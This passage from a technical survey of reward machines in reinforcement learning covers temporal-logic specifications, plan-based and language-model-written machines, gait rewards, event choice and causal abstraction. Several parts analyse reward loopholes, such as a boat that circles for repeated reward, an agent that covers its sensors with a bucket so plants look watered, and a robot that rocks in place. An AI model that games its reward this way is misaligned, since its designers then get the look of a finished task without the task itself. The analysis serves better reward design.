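At step 3 the second boat enters the right arrow again while the machine is in q₁, where only the down arrow counts as progress. With γ = 0.9, the lap returns 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, going back and forth returns −0.81, and staying at the start returns 0. The machine rewards only one lap. To reward every lap, a designer would send the last edge back to q₀ instead of q₄.

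Alechina and Logan also specify the race in temporal logic. Their formula has four parts joined by "and", one for each arrow. If a is an arrow and b is the next arrow clockwise, the part for a is

G(a → X((¬a) U b))

For example, after entering the right arrow, the boat has to stay off that tile until the boat has entered the down arrow. Going back and forth on one tile therefore violates the formula.

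The formula isn't equivalent to the machine, however. It belongs to ordinary temporal logic, where runs are infinite, and describes a boat that circles forever. A boat that never leaves the start also satisfies it, because each part applies only after the boat has entered an arrow. On finite runs the formula fails in a different way. Every arrow requires a later one, and the last arrow of a finite run has none after it, so only runs without any arrows satisfy the formula. An LTLf formula that does match the machine is

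n U (right ∧ X(n U (down ∧ X(n U (left ∧ X(n U up))))))

where n means that no arrow event is true at that step.

### Sequences, free order, safety conditions and loops

Most tasks in this literature combine a few patterns. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte et al., 2019) illustrates several of them in the Minecraft-like grid.

A reward machine represents a sequence of steps as a chain of states. To make a plank, the agent gets wood and then uses a toolshed. The event "wood" moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ with a reward of 0, and "toolshed" moves it from u₁ to the end with a reward of 1. All other events leave the machine in its current state, so the agent may pick up grass on the way. The boat race is a strict sequence, so reaching any arrow other than the next one leads to failure.

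Free ordering needs a state for each combination of finished parts. For "get iron and wood in any order, then use the factory", the machine has four states before the end: nothing, wood only, iron only, and both. "Wood" leads from nothing to wood only and from iron only to both, and "iron" works the same way. "Factory" leads from both to the end with a reward of 1 and has no effect in the other states. Camacho and colleagues write the task as

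F(wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F(iron ∧ F factory)

The formula allows the agent to use the factory once for the wood and once for the iron. The later visit always comes after the agent has collected both materials, so the formula still has the same requirement as the task.

Many tasks fix the order of only some steps. To make an axe, the agent gets wood, uses a workbench and then uses a toolshed. It may get iron at any time before using the toolshed. This gives three stages, each with or without iron, so the machine has six states before the end.

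A safety condition such as "always avoid zombies", written G ¬zombie, adds a failure state and an edge to it from every other state. The remaining edges also need the condition ¬zombie. A rule such as "if it's night, stay in the shelter" becomes G(night → shelter), and the machine fails whenever a label contains "night" but not "shelter". The agent must therefore be in the shelter before nightfall. A designer who wants to let it walk home after dark needs a different formula.

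A loop is a cycle of states. In another example from Camacho and colleagues, the agent collects gems until its bag is full, delivers them to a shed, fetches an empty bag and starts again. The machine needs only three states, connected by the edges "bag full", "shed" and "empty bag", with a reward of 1 on "shed". It does not count gems, because the event "bag full" contains the information it needs. The agent must go around the whole cycle to earn the reward again, whereas the boat could collect its reward of 3 again after two steps.

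### From a formula to a machine

In Camacho and colleagues' translation, the designer writes a list of pairs (r : φ), and the agent receives r at every step where the labels so far satisfy the formula φ. A program first turns each formula into a deterministic automaton, usually by building a nondeterministic one and converting it. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a sequence if at least one path ends in an accepting state. To make it deterministic, the program treats each set of states the automaton could be in as one new state.

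Next, the program runs all the automata in parallel. A state of the reward machine is a tuple with one state from each automaton, and the reward at a step is the sum of the values r whose automata end that step in an accepting state. A five-state automaton for the bridge and a two-state one for the zombies give at most 5 × 2 = 10 machine states. Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine always gives the same rewards as the original list.

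Once the agent has delivered coffee, the formula F(coffee ∧ F office) stays true however the run continues. If the reward is given at every step where the formula is true, the agent would receive it again at every later step. Camacho and colleagues' office formula therefore has an extra clause that allows the agent, once it has coffee, to be in the office only at the last step. Alechina and Logan instead use a task completion reward machine, which gives a reward only on entering a terminal state, where the episode ends. The reward could be, for example, 1 if the state is accepting and −∞ if it is not.

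In the worst case, the size of the machine is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, because each of the two conversions can be exponential. Ignoring constants, a formula of size 5 could produce 2⁵ = 32 nondeterministic states and then 2³², about 4.3 billion, deterministic ones. Typical tasks need far fewer states. The coffee machine has four, and Camacho and colleagues report that translation tools such as Spot work well in practice. A large machine also makes learning harder, because the agent needs values for every pair of environment state and machine state.

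The same translation works for any language whose formulas have equivalent automata, including regular expressions, temporal logic of the past and a subset of the robot programming language Golog. Camacho and colleagues therefore propose reward machines as a common format. A designer can write one part of the reward in LTLf and another as a regular expression, and a single learning algorithm handles both.

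### What an optimal policy satisfies

According to Alechina and Logan, any optimal policy for a task completion machine satisfies the LTLf formula behind it, if the formula can be satisfied. The −∞ penalty matters for this guarantee when actions have uncertain effects. Suppose a short route to the office takes 2 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, but otherwise breaks a decoration on the second step. A safe route takes 10 steps. If breaking a decoration gives 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the safe one only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so the short route is optimal. With −∞, the safe route is optimal. A penalty of 5 would also be enough here, since it lowers the short route's value to 0.36. But if every route carries some risk, a penalty of −∞ makes staying put the best policy.

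The guarantee covers optimal policies, which an agent may not reach in a finite amount of training. It also rests on two assumptions about the specification. The first is that the formula matches what the designer wants. This can fail, as it does when a boat that stays at the start satisfies Alechina and Logan's temporal-logic formula.

The other assumption is that the labels are correct. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. A designer might replace this reward with a machine for G watered, where "watered" means that all the plants have water. If the labelling function computes this event from what the agent sees, the bucket makes the label true. The optimal policy then satisfies the formula on the labels while the plants dry out.

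### Machines from plans

A reward machine can also be too strict. If it accepts only iron bridges when a rope bridge would do, the agent may learn a policy that is optimal for the machine but poor for the task. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by generating the machine from plans.

The designer describes the environment as a list of high-level actions with preconditions and effects. For example, "use factory" requires wood and iron, uses them up and produces a bridge, while "use toolshed" does the same with wood and grass. A planner then searches for plans that reach the goal. A sequential plan fixes the whole order, such as wood, grass, toolshed. If wood and grass can come in either order, a partial-order plan leaves that choice open and requires only that both come before the toolshed. In earlier work, Illanes and colleagues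 built the reward machine from one plan and found that partial-order plans gave better results than sequential ones.

Varricchione and colleagues compute all partial-order plans for the goal and build one machine that permits any of them. Suppose the route over the iron bridge takes 20 steps from the agent's starting point and the route over the rope bridge takes 12. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the discounted return is about 0.14 for the iron bridge and 0.31 for the rope bridge. A machine built only from the iron-bridge plan limits the agent to about 0.14, while the permissive machine lets it find the rope-bridge route.

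Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the permissive machine obtains at least as much reward as an optimal policy for a machine built from any single partial-order plan. If the high-level description captures every feature of the environment that matters for the goal, the policy is also optimal for the underlying task. In three tasks in the Minecraft-like grid, agents with permissive machines obtained more reward than agents with single-plan machines. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of high-level actions, although Varricchione and colleagues expect it to be small in practice. Someone still has to write the high-level description, and if it leaves out the toolshed, the permissive machine will not allow rope bridges either.

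### Machines written by language models

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the work. In most of its experiments, the language model GPT-4o receives a description of the task and writes the reward machine, Python code for the labelling function and an English instruction for each machine state. A second model (or a human) criticises the result, and GPT-4o revises it over several rounds. The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so experience with "pick up a blue key" can help with "pick up a red key". On three long gridworld tasks with keys and doors, an agent with such a machine came close to the maximum reward, while none of the baselines made progress.

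Humans had to correct the machines in three of the seven groups of environments. In one, the machine did not account for the agent dropping the key after picking it up. In another, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. In the third, which used a simulated robot arm, the reward sizes led the robot to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a human rescaled them.

A larger test covered 1,000 gridworld tasks. Several open models wrote the machines and labelling code, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Larger models, such as Qwen3-32B, produced fully correct specifications more reliably than smaller ones. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labelling code. No human corrected any of these machines. The judge was also a Qwen3 model, though not one of the generators, and it may miss some of the errors they make.

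Two of the machines in the paper's appendix have errors that such checks can miss. One is for a task in a 3D Minecraft-like world, where the agent has to collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond in that order. The machine lists its rewards for stone, iron and the diamond on edges out of the initial state, but its transition table has no such edges, so as printed it rewards only wood. The trained agent still completed the whole sequence, so the code probably differed from the printed table or interpreted it more loosely.

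The other is the machine for the robot arm. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their added rewards preserve the optimal policy if no cycle of machine states has a positive total and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the condition on cycles. But in the printed machine, approaching the object earns 0.2, grasping it earns 0.4, and letting go gives a reward of −0.4 and returns the machine to its initial state. Each round therefore earns 0.2, and eight rounds earn more than the final reward of 1.5. This is the same loophole as in the boat race, even though a human had already adjusted this machine's rewards. The optimality argument therefore does not cover this machine. The robots still had higher success rates in most tasks than robots with only a sparse reward, so the cycle did not stop them from learning.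 A program can easily search a machine of five states for cycles with a positive total, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as a next step.

### Gaits for a four-legged robot

A reward machine can also specify how a robot should move. DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, to walk in three gaits. Their labelling function reduces 35 numbers about the robot's body to four events, one for each foot, each true when that foot is in the air.

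In a trot, diagonally opposite feet lift together. If all four feet are on the ground, the right pair to lift next depends on which pair was in the air last, so the reward needs memory. DeFazio and Zhang's machine has two states:

- In q₀, the machine waits until only the front left and back right feet are in the air, and then moves to q₁.
- In q₁, it waits until only the front right and back left feet are in the air, and then moves back to q₀.

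The designer only has to change the conditions on these edges to specify a pace, in which the two feet on the same side lift together, or a bound, in which the front feet alternate with the back feet. Each foot must rise at least 5 cm to count as lifted.

The machine is the general kind, which outputs reward functions. On steps where the machine stays in the same state, the robot's reward is the distance Δx it moves forward, in metres, minus a small energy penalty. When the machine changes state, the reward is 10,000 × tanh(Δx), which is close to 10,000 × Δx for small movements. Moving forward 2 cm gives a reward of about 200 on a step that changes the machine's state and at most 0.02 on any other step.

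Because of this factor, lifting the correct feet while staying in place earns almost nothing, and moving backwards during a change of state is heavily penalized. But moving backwards between changes is barely penalized. A robot that rocks forward 2 cm at each change and back 2 cm in between would lose only about 0.02 of each 200, so it would earn almost as much as a robot that walks. A designer could prevent this by basing the bonus on the distance covered since the last change of state.

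DeFazio and Zhang trained the robot five times per gait, for five million steps each time, and compared the reward machine with four baselines. One had no gait reward. The other three had the same reward as the machine but saw only the robot's current state, its last three states, or its current state together with the four foot events. The agent with the reward machine learned trotting and bounding faster than all four baselines, and learned pacing about as fast as the baseline that saw the foot events. All these results come from simulation.

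## The coffee-or-soda task and the choice of coarse-grained variables

The designer of a reward machine has to choose its events, and every choice discards information. DeFazio and Zhang's four foot events, for example, leave out almost everything about the robot's posture. A small task with two drinks shows what information the events have to keep. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2024) describes a 5 × 5 grid with a coffee machine, a soda, an office and a flower pot. The agent has to bring either drink to the office. Soda always earns a reward of 1. The coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time, and bad coffee earns only 0.1. Walls and one-way doors restrict the agent's movements, and an agent that steps on the flower pot can never leave that cell.

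An ordinary reward machine cannot describe the unreliable coffee, because the machine's current state and the label determine its next state. Corazza and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic reward machine, a variant that Velasquez and colleagues introduced in 2021. It moves from state u to state u′ on the label σ with probability δᵤ(u′ | u, σ), and the reward δᵣ(u, σ, u′) may depend on u′.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Probability | Reward |
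|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀, no drink | coffee | q₁, good coffee | 0.9 | 0 |
| q₀, no drink | coffee | q₂, bad coffee | 0.1 | 0 |
| q₀, no drink | soda | q₃, soda | 1 | 0 |
| q₁, good coffee | office | q₄, end | 1 | 1 |
| q₂, bad coffee | office | q₄, end | 1 | 0.1 |
| q₃, soda | office | q₄, end | 1 | 1 |

All other events leave the machine's state unchanged. The product states ⟨s, u⟩ still form an MDP, with transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) × δᵤ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′)), so Q-learning works as before. If the environment state included the coffee's quality, the designer could use two events, "good coffee" and "bad coffee", and an ordinary reward machine would be enough.

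### Three ways to label the grid

Corazza and colleagues label their grid with four events (coffee, soda, office and flower pot) and with ∅ for bare floor. The machine above uses only the first three events, since the reward never depends on the flower pot.

If a designer merges coffee and soda into a single event, "drink", a run that delivers coffee and a run that delivers soda can have the same labels, such as ∅, {drink}, ∅, {office}. The machine then has to treat the two runs alike, although soda should always earn 1 and coffee should sometimes earn 0.1. This suggests a general test for a set of events. If two runs have the same sequence of labels, the task must give them the same rewards with the same probabilities, or no machine over those events can express the task.

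Before discounting, coffee is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 on average, and soda is worth 1. The reward lost by merging the two events depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, one extra step lowers the value of soda to 0.9, so soda is the better choice only if its route is no longer than the coffee route. An agent with the merged event takes the shorter route, so it can choose the worse drink only when both routes are equally long. With γ = 0.99, soda is worth a detour of up to nine steps, because 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914, and the agent would never take these detours.

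On this map, the merger does not reduce the reward, because the only way from the soda to the office leads over the flower pot. It would reduce the reward if the designer moved the machine to a map with a clear path. Even on this map, though, the designer can no longer state that the soda is a dead end, because "an agent with a drink never reaches the office" is false for coffee.

At the other extreme, every cell could have its own event. These labels record the agent's whole path, so they pass the test for any task that depends only on position. The machine needs no extra states, but its table grows. With four non-terminal states, the table needs 20 entries for five labels, 100 for 25 labels, and 6,724 for a 41 × 41 grid. The table would also encode the map's layout, so if the coffee machine moved by one cell, the designer would have to rewrite the reward machine even though the task was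 the same. With the event "coffee", only the labelling function has to change.

Coarse events therefore suit rewards well. People already state tasks this way when they ask for a coffee and leave the route to the agent. The reward usually depends on only a few distinctions, so the reward machine can stay small. Corazza and colleagues note that a designer may want to reuse a task specification in a new environment with the same goal. This works if a labelling function there can detect the same events, although one that relies on a camera will make some mistakes.

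### Distances instead of events

Coarse events give the agent little guidance while it learns. The label is ∅ at almost every step, whether the agent is approaching the coffee or walking away from it. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to include the distance d to the next target. In a numeric–Boolean reward machine, "the distance decreased" is an event that earns a small reward r, and reaching the target earns a larger reward R. In a numeric reward machine, the agent receives a reward of −d at each step, and the machine changes state when d = 0.

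Rewarding progress can bring back the loophole from the boat race. Suppose γ = 0.9, R = 1 and r = 0.3, and the agent is one step from the only target. Going straight to it returns 1. Stepping away, coming back and then going to the target returns 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.08, and going back and forth forever returns about 1.42. Levina and colleagues show that the shortest path is optimal if r < R(1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.21 here. If there are two targets in opposite corners of the grid and the agent may visit either, every move brings it closer to one of them, and the limit falls to R(1 − γ) = 0.1.

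They tested both machines on 41 × 41 grids without obstacles, where the agent had to visit one, two or three objects in a fixed order. Agents learned faster with either machine than with an ordinary reward machine and automated shaping. With r = 0.1 and R = 1,000, agents with numeric–Boolean machines found the shortest paths, except when they learned with HRM on maps with two objects of each kind. On one of these maps, HRM chose an object 20 steps away over one 21 steps away, and the full tour took 40 steps when 32 would have been enough.

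Agents with numeric machines found the shortest path to a single object, but their policies for two and three objects became optimal only when the final reward was raised from 0 to 10,000 for two objects and to 100,000 for three. Levina and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but the distance penalties may explain why. With γ = 0.9, an agent that steps back and forth beside the first object, at distances of 1 and 2, gets a discounted total of about −15. If it visits the object and the next one is 20 steps away, the penalties on the way there add up to about −101. The agent therefore gets a higher return by never reaching the first object, unless the final reward is large enough to offset those penalties.

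### What the policy sees

An agent can navigate a grid where almost every label is ∅ because its policy π(a | s, u) depends on both the full environment state s and the machine state u. If the policy depended only on the label and u, it would treat every cell labeled ∅ the same way for a given u, and the agent could not plan a route.

In ordinary state abstraction, the policy really does see only a summary. A function φ groups environment states, and the policy chooses an action from the group φ(s). The groups must therefore preserve everything the agent needs in order to act well. Bisimulation is a precise form of this requirement. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the standard definition, in which any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group must satisfy two conditions for every action a:

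- The expected rewards are equal: R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a).
- The chances of reaching each group G are equal: P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a).

Their example is a robot that washes dishes. Kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper can belong to the same group, because the wallpaper affects neither the reward nor what happens to the dishes, but kitchens with different numbers of dirty plates must be in separate groups.

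Groups based on labels alone fail the second condition. For example, moving east from a bare cell just west of the coffee machine leads to coffee, while moving east from a bare cell in a distant corridor leads to more bare floor. A bisimulation would have to separate these cells, but a labelling function doesn't need to, because the policy can still distinguish them.

A designer can combine state abstraction, which makes the learning problem smaller, with a reward machine, which makes it larger. If grouped states also produce the same labels with the same probabilities, the smaller environment works with every reward machine over those events. The designer can then leave out details such as the wallpaper, unless one of the events depends on them.

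State abstraction can also start from yes-or-no facts like the events of a reward machine. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, use facts such as "the battery level is at least 2". They look for minimal combinations of facts that guarantee an outcome, such as a high risk of running out of power, and group states that share these combinations. In their running example, an electric taxi, the model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid, although many of these states carry the same risk of an empty battery. On several standard benchmarks, grouping states this way produced small models with near-optimal policies. Finding the combinations currently requires analyzing the whole model, which removes much of the benefit when the model is large. However, combinations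 found in a small model often worked for larger versions of it too.

Reward machine states also group things, but they group histories. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) studies a related grouping called causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about future observations. If the observations in the office showed only the agent's position, a causal state would not record whether the agent had coffee, but a reward machine has to.

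### Adding knowledge of the map

The drinks machine describes the task correctly but contains no information about the map. Suppose an agent could choose any label at each step, as in the automated shaping method. With γ = 0.9, the plan "soda, then office" would be worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and "coffee, then office" would be worth 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ 0.82. The soda plan looks better, but the agent cannot deliver soda, and a learner has to discover this by exploring the map while carrying one, possibly in many episodes.

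Corazza and colleagues let the designer supply this knowledge in a temporal logic-based causal diagram, a notation that Paliwal and colleagues introduced in 2023. The diagram is a graph whose nodes are LTLf formulas, and an arrow from φ to ψ means G(φ → ψ). The diagram for the drinks grid has two arrows:

- G(soda → (¬office) W pot). After getting the soda, the agent does not reach the office before it hits the flower pot. The operator W, "weak until", is like U except that the second event need never happen.
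- G(pot → G ¬office). After hitting the flower pot, the agent never reaches the office.

The diagram holds for an environment if every sequence of labels that can occur there satisfies it. The method turns the diagram into a deterministic automaton, which enters a rejecting state as soon as a sequence becomes impossible. It then runs this automaton and the reward machine in parallel as one combined machine.

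The combined machine gives the same rewards as before, except when the causal automaton enters its rejecting state. The reward is then a penalty m that is too low for any later reward to make up for:

m = −1 − max |r| − max v(u)

Here r ranges over the rewards of the original machine and v(u) over the values of its states. Both maxima are 1 in the drinks task, so m = −3. (The diagram in the paper shows −1, which would also be low enough here.) Next, the method computes the value of each combined state, again as if the agent could choose the labels:

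v(u) = max over σ of Σ δᵤ(u′ | u, σ) [δᵣ(u, σ, u′) + γv(u′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states u′. For an agent with a soda, the choices are:

| Situation | Next event | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| has soda | office | −3 | end, because this sequence is impossible |
| has soda | flower pot | 0 | has soda and has hit the pot |
| has soda | anything else | 0 | same situation |
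| has soda and has hit the pot | office | −3 | end, because this sequence is impossible |
| has soda and has hit the pot | anything else | 0 | same situation |

After the flower pot, the value satisfies v = max(−3, 0.9v), so v = 0. Before the flower pot, the agent can get −3 by "reaching" the office or 0 by doing anything else, so the value is again 0. The plan through the soda is now worth 0, and the value of the initial state falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, the value of the coffee plan. The same calculation applies to an agent that already has coffee and then picks up the soda. Picking up the soda changes the state of the causal automaton but not that of the original machine, and the value under the causal automaton falls to 0.

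A state with a best-case value of 0 might still have penalties for the agent to avoid, so the method repeats the calculation with the sign of every original reward reversed. If the value is 0 again, the agent's future return is 0 whatever it does, and the method makes the state terminal. In the drinks task, the episode now ends as soon as the agent picks up the soda.

Corazza and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the modified machine converges to an optimal policy for the original task if the diagram holds. If somebody removed the flower pot without updating the diagram, the episode would still end at the soda, and the agent would never discover that it could now deliver the soda. The designer would only have to correct the diagram, though, because the map is described there, separately from the task in the reward machine.

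The experiments compare the method with QRM on the original machine, averaged over 20 runs, in four tasks:

| Task | Grid | Knowledge in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| deliver coffee or soda | 5 × 5 | the soda is a dead end |
| open doors A and B in any order | 3 × 3 | door A traps the agent, so B must come first |
| open doors A, B, C and D in any order | 6 × 6 | door D traps the agent, so it must come last |
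| fetch a key and leave by the matching exit | 17 × 9 | one-way doors cut off some exits |

The agent with the diagram learned faster than the baseline in all four tasks. Corazza and colleagues also added a redundant automaton to the drinks task, which made the machine five times larger, but the agent learned just as fast. In each grid, the diagram showed a dead end that the baseline had to discover, so the experiments show how much correct knowledge of dead ends can speed up learning. They did not test a diagram with false information, and the maps are small enough that a designer can easily see the dead ends.

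### Three meanings of "causal"

The diagrams that Corazza and colleagues call causal only describe regularities in the order of events. In the drinks grid, "soda" is never followed by "office" because the walls and the flower pot, not the soda itself, keep the agent out of the office. If the agent got a soda at its starting cell, it could deliver the soda by the same route as a coffee, and the regularity would no longer hold.

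In work on state abstraction, "causal" refers to the variables that influence reward. The environment state is a list of variables, such as position, battery level and wallpaper colour. A graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the current value of the first affects the next value of the second, and an arrow from a variable to the reward if the reward depends directly on that variable. The causal ancestors of the reward are all the variables with a path of arrows to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a state abstraction that keeps exactly these ancestors is a model-irrelevance abstraction, also called a bisimulation.

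The theorem covers a family of environments with the same underlying dynamics, such as kitchens with different wallpaper. It assumes that each observation reveals the underlying state, that the variables do not affect one another within a time step, and that each environment in the family results from an intervention on one variable.

Keeping only the direct causes of the reward would not be enough to predict the return. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard benchmark in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. But whether the pole is about to fall also depends on the velocities of the cart and the pole, so the agent needs all four variables to predict its return.

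The ancestors can also include things the agent has no influence over. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an earlier method would drop the traffic light from a self-driving car's state because the car cannot change the light. Their method trains a model to predict the reward with and without each variable, and treats the variable as a direct cause if the prediction gets clearly worse without it. It uses a similar test to find the arrows between state variables. In simulated robot tasks, agents using the resulting abstractions learned almost as efficiently as an agent given the correct variables.

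In the drinks task, the reward depends on the label and the machine state, and the label depends on the agent's position, so position is an ancestor of the reward. A policy given only the label and the machine state would have enough information to predict the current reward but not to choose a good action. A CartPole agent given only the cart's position and the pole's angle would have the same problem.

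The third meaning comes from structural causal models, which describe what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), a model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention X ← x replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The model also lists the allowed interventions.

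A structural causal model of the drinks grid might have three endogenous variables:

- D is the drink the agent picks up, coffee or soda. An exogenous variable sets it.
- P is 1 if the flower pot stands between the soda and the office, and 0 if it does not. Another exogenous variable sets it.
- O is 0 if D = soda and P = 1. Otherwise it is 1, and the agent reaches the office.

If P is 1 in every run, an observer will see that soda never reaches the office, as the temporal diagram also shows. The structural model also covers the intervention P ← 0, which removes the flower pot. The equation for O then gives 1 for soda too, so the model predicts that the agent could deliver it.

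Setting a variable can have different consequences from observing it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is on with probability 0.5, daylight comes in with probability 0.5, and the room is light if at least one of these sources is on. The room is light with probability 7/8. Removing one bulb lowers this to 3/4, and removing both lowers it to 1/2. Someone who sees that the room is dark can conclude that both bulbs are off. But intervening to set the light level to 0 would not switch off the bulbs, because their equations do not contain the light level. Judgements of blame need a model of this kind, because they depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

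### When a coarse causal model is faithful to a fine one

Structural causal models can use coarse variables too, but a poor choice of variables makes the effects of interventions ambiguous. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol. Early studies put patients on diets that changed it, and some found that raising it increased heart disease while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it. Suppose for illustration that the risk is LDL minus HDL. A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180 and a risk of 80. With an LDL of 100 and an HDL of 80, the total is still 180, but the risk is only 20. Setting total cholesterol to 180 therefore has no definite effect on the risk.

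The merged event "drink" has the same defect. "Give the agent a drink" could mean coffee, which the agent can deliver, or soda, which it can't. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online explanation of the work by Rubenstein and colleagues, says that a coarse variable is a good choice if all the ways of setting it at the fine level have the same effect. Whether this holds depends on the effect of interest. Total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total, and "drink" would be a good variable on a map where the agent could deliver either drink to the office for the same reward.

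Rubenstein and colleagues make the condition precise with two maps. The map τ turns each setting of the fine variables into a setting of the coarse ones, and ω turns each allowed intervention on the fine model into an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_fine under i) = P_coarse under ω(i)

On the left, we intervene in the fine model and then summarise the resulting distribution with τ. On the right, we first translate the intervention and then apply it to the coarse model. Both routes must lead to the same distribution. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that it can be carried out. If one fine intervention extends another by setting more variables, their coarse versions must stand in the same relation.

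Beckers and Halpern argue that this definition is too permissive for two reasons. First, a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between the models. Suppose a lamp is on when two switches are in different positions, and a fair coin sets the second switch. Flipping the first switch always changes whether the lamp is on, but the probability of light is 1/2 for either position. A coarse model in which the coin alone determines whether the lamp is on therefore satisfies the definition, even though it wrongly implies that flipping the first switch would never change the lamp. Second, the designer can choose ω separately from τ, and a clever choice can hide differences between the interventions.

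They therefore propose a series of stricter definitions. A uniform transformation has to work for every probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which excludes the lamp example. In an abstraction, τ also determines how interventions translate, so the designer can no longer choose ω freely. A strong abstraction must also allow every intervention on the coarse variables. A constructive abstraction sorts the fine variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from its own group. The coarse model may ignore a leftover group, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes explicit.

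Beckers and Halpern give the example of a vote with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The coarse model replaces the individual voters with three groups of 33 and records only the number of votes in each group and which side won. If members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, the coarse model correctly predicts the effect of running an advertisement. But an intervention that makes voter 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, because it fixes one vote without determining the group's total. The coarse model is an exact transformation only because the fine model does not allow interventions on individual voters.

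Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also treats it as central. They conjectured that, under some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, an online review of their paper, John Wentworth doubted this. He withdrew his first counterexample, about particles and fluids, but proposed another. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) later gave more examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

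The four events of the drinks grid fail these stricter tests if each event is a separate yes-or-no variable. All four depend on the agent's position, so the fine variables can't be divided among them. They also don't form a strong abstraction, because no cell contains both the coffee machine and the office, and so no intervention can set "coffee" and "office" to true at once. A single five-valued variable for the kind of cell would solve this problem, but interventions on it could still be ambiguous. "Put the agent on bare floor" could mean any of the bare cells, and the next event depends on which one, so the instruction is as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to 180".

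Some of these failures may be tolerable in practice. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) allows the coarse model's predictions to differ from the fine model's by up to a fixed amount. A comment on Wentworth's review explains that the approximation can also give more weight to likely interventions. For example, a model of room temperature doesn't have to be right about an unlikely intervention such as freezing one half of the room and burning the other.

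A labelling function on its own doesn't satisfy any of the three meanings of "causal". Like the map τ, it turns fine descriptions into coarse ones, but it has no equations for the coarse variables and no account of interventions. It provides the vocabulary for regularities such as "soda never reaches the office", but someone still has to check whether they hold in the environment. The label is a direct cause of the reward because the designer defined the reward that way. To act well, the agent also needs the reward's other ancestors, which it gets from the full environment state.

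## The gold mining task and uncertain event detection

A well-chosen set of events only helps if the agent can detect them. In the gridworlds so far, the labelling function looked up the agent's cell and was always right. A robot with a camera has to estimate which events are true and will sometimes be wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, explain the consequences with a mining robot on a small grid. The robot earns a reward of 1 for digging up at least one piece of gold and taking it to a depot. Four cells on the far side of the grid yield gold, and two cells nearer the depot yield worthless iron pyrite, which the robot cannot reliably tell from gold.

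The robot knows its position, and for each of the six cells it has an estimated probability that digging there yields gold. The estimates for the two pyrite cells are 0.6 and 0.3.

### One wrong label

Before the task ends, the reward machine is in one of two states, u₀ ("no gold") or u₁ ("has gold"). The event "gold" moves it from u₀ to u₁, and "depot" then ends the task with a reward of 1. Suppose the robot treats "gold" as true whenever its estimate is at least 0.5, and it digs at the 0.6 cell.

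| Step | True label | True machine state | Predicted label | Predicted machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digs up pyrite | ∅ | u₀ | {gold} | u₁ |
| walks to the depot | ∅ | u₀ | ∅ | u₁ |
| reaches the depot | {depot} | u₀, reward 0 | {depot} | end, reward 1 |

Only the first label is wrong, but the predicted machine state stays wrong because no transition leads from u₁ back to u₀. The opposite mistake, in which the robot digs up gold and the detector misses it, is easier to correct. The prediction stays at u₀ until the next "gold" label corrects it. In general, an error lasts until a label makes the true and predicted machine states the same.

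### A hidden machine state

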